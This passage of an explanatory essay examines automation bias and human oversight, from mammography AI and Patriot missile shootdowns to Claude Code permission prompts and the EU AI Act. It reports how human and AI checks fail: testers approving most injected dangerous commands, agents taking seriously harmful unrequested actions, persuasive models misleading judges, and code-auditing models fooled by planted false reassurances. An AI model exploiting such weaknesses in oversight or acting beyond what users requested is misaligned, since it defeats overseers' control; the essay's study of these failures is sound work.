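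Most of the increase in the hit rate came from finding more cancers at screening, and the small reduction in cancers between screenings could have been due to chance. If the rate of cancers between screenings had been 1.76 in both groups, the hit rate with AI would still have risen to 78.4%. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have appeared years later, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received treatment they didn't need.

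Results from other programmes also favour AI, though the size of the benefit varies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without. In a Swedish study that replaced one of two radiologists with AI, detection was 4% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that German screening of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with almost no change in recalls. These women were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

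These gains are compatible with a large loss on the cancers that AI misses. If s is the share of cancers the AI marks, then

change in hit rate = s × gain on marked cancers − (1 − s) × loss on unmarked cancers

Suppose the AI marks 90% of cancers and readers lose 32 percentage points on the rest, as in Taib's experiment. The loss lowers the overall hit rate by only 3.2 points, so the AI still helps if readers find at least 3.6 points more of the marked cancers. A gain of 11 points on the marked cancers would raise the overall hit rate by 6.7 points, the improvement in the Swedish trial. But if the AI marks only 69% of cancers, as in the test by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, readers need a gain of more than 14 points to break even. The radiologists in that test already found 81% of cancers without help, which left less room for improvement, and their hit rate fell with the AI.

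The Swedish trial cannot show how often radiologists missed a cancer because the AI didn't flag it. About 82 women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, but nobody knows which of them a radiologist would have recalled without AI. Researchers could investigate this by mixing those women's mammograms with many normal ones and asking radiologists to read them with and without the software's output.

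## Missile warnings and military targeting

People who check warnings of a missile attack may have only minutes to decide, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's mark can order another scan. A mistake about a missile warning can also kill someone almost at once. Two cases dominate discussion of whether people can overrule such warnings. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, treated a satellite warning of incoming nuclear missiles as false. In 2003 American crews operating the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft after it reported enemy missiles.

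### Petrov and the five missiles

Petrov, an engineer and lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for Oko, a network of satellites that detected missile launches by their hot exhaust. On 26 September 1983, Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the false warning. Petrov had instructions to pass such a warning up the chain of command, but by his own account he phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction.

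Petrov later said he doubted the warning because he expected an American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar had detected nothing. The radar could not have helped much at first, because a missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive and stays below the radar's horizon for much of that time. He therefore had to judge the warning mainly by its plausibility.

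His job was to assess the warning, and he could not launch anything, though popular versions of the story sometimes say he could launch missiles. The country's leaders would have decided whether to retaliate, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported an attack. He did not know that the warning was false, and recalled thinking that the odds were about even.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

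Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide. Friendly aircraft are supposed to answer an electronic query known as IFF (identification friend or foe), but the Tornado did not. The crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

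The software had already used the lack of an IFF answer as one of its criteria for classifying the object as a missile, so it gave the crew no independent confirmation of the threat. It was also weak evidence because the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

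The inquiry also criticised the software's criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the threat known to exist in Iraq. The crew's training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

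### A precaution that failed

Accounts of the second shootdown, on 2 April, disagree about what went wrong. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently meaning only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

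The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a different explanation from US Central Command. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile. Each site's report made the others "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch.

If Central Command is right, the operators gave too much weight to agreement between similar systems, as the school police at Kenwood did with several reports based on one video. But if Hawley is right, the officer didn't confirm the alert, so the incident is poor evidence that alerts make people see threats. It would instead show that a human check can fail because the person doesn't know what their own command will do.

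### Why Petrov waited and the Patriot crew fired

Petrov had much more reason to wait than the Patriot crew, who thought a missile was about to hit them. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, and radar would eventually have shown whether they were real. A false report of an attack might have helped to start a nuclear war. Even if the Patriot crew had trusted their system as much as Petrov trusted his, they would have had reason to act on less evidence.

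Patriot crews had also learned to trust the system more. Hawley attributes the Army's faith in automatic operation to Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Army then reduced crews' experience and training, although Hawley had warned about the dangers of automation in a 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Limited attention may therefore have contributed to the shootdowns, as it may have to the results of the simulator experiments.

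The Patriot system made few mistakes relative to the number of aircraft it could have hit. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. It also mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. But because enemy missiles were so rare, those two mistakes made up 18% of its 11 engagements. The board recommended giving operators more control, but accepted that a heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation. None of the nine missiles caused any damage, so the crews' readiness to fire may also have saved lives.

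Giving people more control can lead to other mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis, a similar Navy system whose crews learn to rely more on their own judgement. In 1988 an Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to the paper, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested that an attack was likely that weekend. The crew's expectations could therefore have primed them to see a threat without any false alert from Aegis.

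In December 2024 another Aegis ship, the USS Gettysburg, mistakenly fired at two American jets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed established patterns of miscommunication and oversights.

### Friend or enemy

Researchers can study how people respond to wrong advice more systematically through experiments than through accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The experimenters described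 the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. They followed advice from a well-tested human more often than from a well-tested AI, but from an AI still in testing more often than from a human still in training, so they did not generally prefer the AI.

The effect of AI advice also varied with people's background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. In a statistical model, people with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for those with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while greater knowledge makes them more aware of its limits. The 16% figure is less certain because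 few people scored that high, and only 25 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

Changing an answer is not necessarily automation bias. Participants averaged 53% in the practice rounds, where guessing would score 50%, so they had good reason to follow an adviser that sounded competent. Since the advice was random, it would have contradicted their first answer about half the time. They therefore accepted at most about 46% of the advice that contradicted them. Given what they had been told about the well-tested advisers, they seem more likely to have trusted the advice too little than too much.

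Experiments with military personnel are scarce. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 US Army officer cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The last two rows of the table give shares of all the easier trials with AI advice.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
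| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change their answer after correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept good advice from a machine, and conclude that it was equally common in both groups. However, judging by the number of trials, this row appears to include people whose first answer was right and who had no reason to change it.

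A rough calculation is more favourable to the cadets and suggests they were fairly good at telling which advice to follow. If half of the AI's advice was right and the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, they would have accepted about half of the correct advice that contradicted them, but only about a tenth of the wrong advice.

Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish that it does. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were still less likely than the public to follow wrong advice in a statistical model that allowed for practice scores and background in AI. The cadets were also in no danger during the test, unlike the Patriot crew.

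### AI recommendations in targeting

Armed forces now also use AI to find targets. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US forces reportedly used Maven to cut the time needed to get information to senior commanders for a decision from hours or days to minutes. They attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

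If the 20 people handled as many targets as the earlier cell, they spent about 99% less staff time on each. Much of the saving may have been in gathering and combining data, so it does not show how long anyone spent checking a recommendation. No armed force appears to have published that figure.

How long people spent on these checks is a central issue in the dispute over Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that they had spent as little as 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later newspaper reporting, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use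 of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before a strike.

If reviewers barely looked at the evidence, more time and better information might help them catch mistakes. But if commanders had decided to accept a high risk of error, even a careful reviewer who followed their rules would have approved many of the same strikes.

US policy requires human oversight of the use of force, but a person's approval can mean little in practice. Hawley writes that air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. Developers and users sometimes thought that having "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet it. Critics of AI targeting similarly fear that operators will passively accept whatever the software recommends.

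### What two famous incidents can prove

Petrov rejected a false warning under great pressure, and the trained crew that shot down the Tornado accepted one. These two cases don't show how often people accept false warnings. Patriot crews fired on two false missile tracks in 2003, but the public reports don't give the number they rejected. They may have fired on every false track they saw, or on only 2% if they saw 100.

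As with other accidents, the public record leaves out most of the mistakes that someone caught in time. Even Petrov's decision stayed secret until the 1990s, when his former commander, Yuri Votintsev, revealed it.

Both cases were also false alarms, so they cannot show how well the same people would have recognised a real attack. Petrov doubted the warning partly because it showed only five missiles, and that reasoning would also have led him to doubt a real attack of that size.

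The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* is a rare record of warnings that ended harmlessly. During the 1991 Gulf War, radar misidentified returning American B-52 bombers as Scud missiles, and troops spent two hours in chemical protection suits. False alarms became less common after the first eight days, possibly because people's judgement improved or procedures changed. Three of five false alarms in late December 1990 came from real missiles that Iraq was test-launching.

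Tests could provide better figures because the testers know which tracks are real. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in Army tests of later Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script, but he does not give a rate. He also reports that the Army now teaches crews to question the system's classifications.

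## People checking the work of more capable AI

The Army now teaches Patriot crews to question their system. Such training makes sense when a machine is often wrong, but newer AI systems are right far more often on many tasks. They also give reasons for their answers and recommend actions, and some carry out those actions once a person approves. These systems may draw on more knowledge of the subject than the person checking them has.

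### When most vetoes are mistakes

Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 actions, and 990 of them are right. A verifier with independent evidence about each one approves 90% of the right recommendations and 10% of the wrong ones.

| Recommendation | Approved | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 891 | 99 |
| Wrong | 1 | 9 |

The verifier prevents nine of the ten wrong actions, but 99 of the 108 vetoes (92%) are mistakes. Counting both kinds of error, the verifier makes 100 mistakes, while someone who approved everything without looking would make ten. Because the verifier withholds 11 right actions for every wrong one, vetoing pays only if a wrongful action costs more than 11 times as much as a wrongly withheld one. In general,

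break-even cost ratio = (right recommendations × share of them vetoed) ÷ (wrong recommendations × share of them vetoed)

With the same verifier, the ratio is 1 if the AI is right 90% of the time and 111 if it is right 99.9% of the time, so the verifier's vetoes become harder to justify as the AI improves. This is the base-rate problem again, except that the rare event is now the AI's mistake.

Usually the best response is to veto less often. The verifier in the example has a d′ of 2.56. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, they should veto only when their evidence is at least 99 times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. They would then stop about three of the ten wrong actions and block only one right one. A verifier with a d′ of 1 would almost never see evidence that strong, so they should approve everything. Deferring to the machine is rational for such a person,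 but the organisation is then paying someone to approve actions that would have gone ahead anyway.

The AI's reasons can make checking less reliable if the verifier uses them in place of independent evidence. A wrong recommendation with a convincing explanation looks much like a right one. If the AI were right 99% of the time, and a verifier who could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones vetoed 10% of each, they would block 99 right actions for every wrong one.

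Irreversible actions are the main exception. If wrongly deleting a company's records is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly delaying a deletion, the 99 mistaken vetoes do 99 units of harm and the nine correct ones prevent 9,000. A mistaken veto does little harm because the deletion can go ahead tomorrow. Petrov could similarly wait for radar to confirm or contradict the satellites. But waiting can also do permanent harm, for example to a patient with sepsis, and then the severe harm of a wrong action is not enough by itself to justify a veto.

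### People and AI compared with either alone

Adding a person to an AI system has often made its decisions worse. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better than the people, but it outperformed both when the people were better.

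That pattern fits the veto calculation, because a person who checks a better decision-maker will often overrule it when it is right. The losses were in decision-making, while combinations of people and AI did better at creating content. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall gain or loss. All of these experiments predate today's models, so they are better evidence of how people combine advice with their own judgement than of how large the losses would be now.

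People can also fail to benefit from AI because they trust it too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and the predictions did not improve their performance on average. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI notice the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two unrelated signs of disease would be. Telling people to trust the AI more would not correct this second mistake.

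### Checking figures and grades

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check a machine's work when the evidence is in front of them. Their paper, *Bias in the Loop*, appeared in the Harvard Data Science Review in 2026. Online, 2,784 participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect.

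People who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This difference in accuracy disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics. A little extra work made people less willing to object, and the same could happen wherever approving takes one click and objecting requires an explanation.

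About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those with a lower opinion of it were more accurate. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so rejecting every figure without looking would have scored 57%, and accepting every figure 43%. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures. If 99% of the figures had been correct, that habit would probably have made them the less accurate group, so the result does not mean that organisations should hire sceptics.

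How often participants caught the AI's mistakes depended heavily on the kind of mistake. They caught 82% of typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that took similar knowledge to verify. People who did not understand the rules therefore both missed errors and failed to accept a correct figure. A more capable AI presumably swaps fewer digits, so a larger share of its mistakes may be the kind that people seldom catch.

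Experts can leave errors uncorrected even when the right answer is obvious. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with each of its five answers labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. The rest saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or an AI, then asked teachers for their own grade. The table shows the average gap between the teachers' grades and the grade the work deserved.

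| Suggested grade | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues found that the error remaining after a harsh suggestion was 0.30 points (22%) larger when the suggestion came from an AI. The difference for lenient suggestions could easily be due to chance.

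The AI label therefore had a real but small effect. Teachers who thought a colleague had suggested the grade also gave grades far from the deserved one, even though the list showed which answers were correct. No group graded without a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the suggestion and how much to teachers' own ways of grading.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the result for harsh grades by saying that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The teachers' ratings do not clearly support this. Teachers rated even the harsh AI as less able than the human grader, though by a smaller margin, and they gave these ratings after choosing their own grade. If people do take bad news from an AI as a sign of competence, verifiers might accept false alerts more readily than false reassurance. But Taib's radiologists did roughly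 the opposite, since they were misled more when the AI failed to mark something than when it marked something falsely.

Hiring managers can't check an AI's recommendations against a list of correct answers, because there is seldom one right candidate. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between applicants with and without simulated AI recommendations. Their choices showed little bias without recommendations, but they followed severely biased recommendations around 90% of the time, so their earlier lack of bias did not make them a good check on the AI.

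### Supervising AI on unfamiliar questions

Scalable oversight refers to methods that would let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise more capable AI. In an encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who questioned a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that part of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy will help less as models come to know everything their supervisors know.

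Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that few participants could answer, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, discussed them with a language model, and answered again. The model's initial answer was right for three of the four questions. Participants were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's initial answers.

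The discussion did help some people find the model's mistakes. They ended with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model started with the wrong one. In 20 of these the model changed its answer during the discussion, and in 40 others people noticed contradictions or pieced together the right answer. But judging by the overall accuracy, participants also failed to accept about 100 of the model's 576 right answers. If they made both kinds of error at the same rates with a model that was right 99% of the time, taking a wrong action would have to be nearly 50 times as bad as blocking a right one to justify their vetoes.

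The second study gave people more time and better evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read a detailed answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. The pattern was the same among those who could earn $15 for every correct answer.

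Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, which was also Taylor's explanation for the officers who expected a gun. A long wrong answer may contain many true statements, and people who confirm a few of them may conclude that the whole answer is correct. Another possibility is that some questions are themselves misleading, so that people who never saw the AI's answer would also find evidence for the wrong answer.

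Another ten people researched the questions without AI and averaged 73%, about the same as those who saw the AI's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had the AI's help, and two scored below 60%. The AI's answers seem to have pulled everyone's scores towards its own accuracy of 75%, which would have helped the weakest researchers and held back the best, though ten people are too few to be sure.

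More capable models may also argue better for wrong answers. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, language models argued for assigned answers, half of which were wrong. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate as a result. An AI that chooses its own answers will usually argue for the right one, so its persuasiveness will usually help the verifier, but it does harm when the answer is wrong and the verifier needs to catch the error.

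### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer. It originally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, in which people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving.

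Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so this figure alone is not evidence of carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do not approve everything, though they may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because it is dangerous.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They also ran the same commands through an AI classifier that blocks risky actions. The table shows what happened to the dangerous commands. Figures for the smaller groups were calculated from Anthropic's totals.

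| Tester's decision | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. Using both would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943, because the testers blocked 15% of the commands that the automated check also blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

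Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests. This looks like fatigue, but people who click through requests without reading them would also reach the 50th sooner.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automated approval the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the automated check blocked in the experiment, so readers cannot work out how harmful a dangerous command must be to justify the check's blocking commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested. Users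 had chosen their own approval mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

The veto calculation leaves out the time people spend reading requests. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. People who catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would have to read about 7,400 requests to stop one. At ten seconds each, that takes about 20 hours. Preventing the loss of a company's data is worth far more than 20 hours of work, but the people reading the requests would feel that almost all of those hours were wasted.

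Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business runs on, even though testers approved six in seven dangerous commands. Someone who reviews a few important changes a week can give each one more attention than someone who answers dozens of routine requests an hour. The drop from 17% to 5% gives some support to reducing the number of requests, but that would probably not be enough, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

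### Thousands of software flaws

People who maintain software also receive large numbers of security flaw reports from AI, and each real flaw takes work to fix. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can look for security flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws directly to open-source projects and records them in a public ledger.

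*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers a critical review by the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic had reported thousands of flaws, but by early November the ledger listed only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 of them since September, while the number of recorded fixes rose by 15.

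Maintainers did not necessarily dismiss the reports behind these figures, since a fix takes time to write and test, and someone has to record it. Cornelißen (2026) argues in *Glasswing* that part of VulnCheck's criticism depends on a reading that Anthropic's numbers do not support. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a higher count from the end of November, with 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, which is still only about 12%.

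It is also unclear how many of the reports deserve a fix. Anthropic's ledger lists the share of true findings as 94.2%, but VulnCheck doubts this figure because of the number of duplicates and withdrawn findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Those reports came from a scanner that leaves validation to the maintainers, so the two figures may describe different kinds of report.

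If the 94.2% figure is roughly right, maintainers have a different problem from hospital clinicians, who override many warnings because they are irrelevant. Maintainers could trust every report and still fall behind. Leaving some reports for later may be sensible, since attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, as far as VulnCheck knows. But a serious flaw could be left waiting in the same queue as hundreds of minor ones.

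### Whether an AI verifier escapes the problem

Organisations can respond to this volume by having another AI do the checking. An AI verifier does not get tired, and Anthropic's automated check blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted. But an AI verifier can still rely too much on another machine's output.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with language models that looked for security flaws in short pieces of code. The models also received notes like those from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were deliberately false. A false reassurance stated that flawed code contained a safety check that was missing, and a false alarm stated that repaired code lacked a check it had. The study covered 16,572 audits by 11 model configurations from four companies.

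DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flawed pieces of code with true notes about them, but only 64% with false reassurances. It correctly cleared 79% of the repaired code after false alarms, compared with 67% after true notes, which is the opposite of what an attacker would want. The false alarms apparently led it to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then found. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false reassurances.

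Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False reassurances caused the share of flaws found to fall by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of them, while false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any model. Neither kind of note had much effect on one model that called nearly all code flawed.

The models' main failing seems to be that they do not check the notes. When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to check each note separately, it rejected 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms. Similarly, Taib's radiologists, when reassured by the AI, missed cancers that they could find without it. The DeepSeek model's separate checks also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so an AI verifier that handles false alarms well may do so partly because it dismisses warnings too readily in general.

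Telling the models to treat reassurances as unproven claims seemed to help at first, but the improvement shrank on new code and could have been due to chance. Checking the notes in a separate step before the audit worked better. With this step, the DeepSeek model found 66% of the flaws despite false reassurances, up from 54%. A second model improved by only half as much, and that improvement could also have been due to chance.

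These experiments used invented notes and small pieces of code, and did not include models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Stronger models may check reassurances more carefully. Even a very good AI verifier would make the job harder for any person who checks after it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the automated check blocks 89% of those, the person would see about one dangerous command in every 9,000.

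### How a human check could become more useful

A verifier could use an AI's confidence scores to decide which recommendations to check, if the scores were well calibrated. This means, for example, that the AI is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Suppose that the AI in the first example marks 50 of its 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and that these include eight of its ten mistakes. A verifier who checked only those 50 would veto about seven wrong recommendations and four right ones. The vetoes would then do more good than harm even if vetoing a right recommendation were as bad as approving a wrong one, and the verifier would have 950 fewer recommendations to read. Two mistakes would go through unchecked, so irreversible actions might still need a check however confident the AI was. Badly calibrated scores would be worse than none, because they would direct the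 verifier's attention away from the mistakes.

The evidence could also become easier to check. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught most errors they could see by comparing a figure with the table. An AI that reports a software flaw could supply a short test that makes the program fail, and a maintainer could run the test without following the AI's reasoning. This works less well for judging whether a change is wise or whether someone might misuse it.

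AI might also help the verifier find fault with another AI's answer. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants who read arguments for both answers before questioning the model were more accurate when the model was wrong than participants who did not. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

Other help from AI has been less successful. In the second study, half of the freelancers received a list of AI-written questions to research, and they did no better than the rest. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help. A newer model might write better questions, although it would presumably also write more convincing wrong answers.

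Finally, people can contribute information that the AI lacks. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists performed better when they received contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have, although the AI's predictions had not helped them on average. Similarly, the user of a coding agent may know that the folder it is about to delete holds the only copy of last year's accounts, even when nothing in the command or the files shows this.

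## Legal duties of human oversight and the designs that make a check work

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will soon require human oversight of many AI systems, although people who check a machine's work often add little to it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, policing and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text as amended to July 2026. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation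 bias, which the article describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

The article does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. These are the fields where a false match could do the most harm.

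A second verifier mainly protects against false alarms. Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, ten of them real, and each verifier confirms 90% of real matches and 10% of false ones. One verifier would confirm nine real matches and 99 false ones. Two who judged independently would both confirm about eight real matches and ten false ones. But if the second verifier saw the first one's verdict and always agreed, the result would be the same as with one verifier. The word "separately" is therefore important. Skitka's two-person crews, who worked together, made as many errors as individuals did.

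None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law regulates. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

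Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not the opposite failure, in which people wrongly dismiss outputs because of alert fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore design systems that encourage people to reject too many outputs, while the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about bear the consequences of wrong rejections.

The duty to make people aware of automation bias also falls on the provider, who does not control the verifiers' workload or working conditions. A provider might try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should instead require measures that reduce the bias.

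### Green's objection and the case for testing

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people cannot do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can both blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

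The first claim has good evidence in some settings. For example, Anthropic's testers approved six in seven dangerous commands. But it is too strong as a general rule, since Baltimore County's safety office rejected the alert about a bag of Doritos in less than two minutes. The second claim does not depend on people always failing, because an agency that has never measured how well its verifiers perform can use their presence to justify a system whether they are good or bad at the job.

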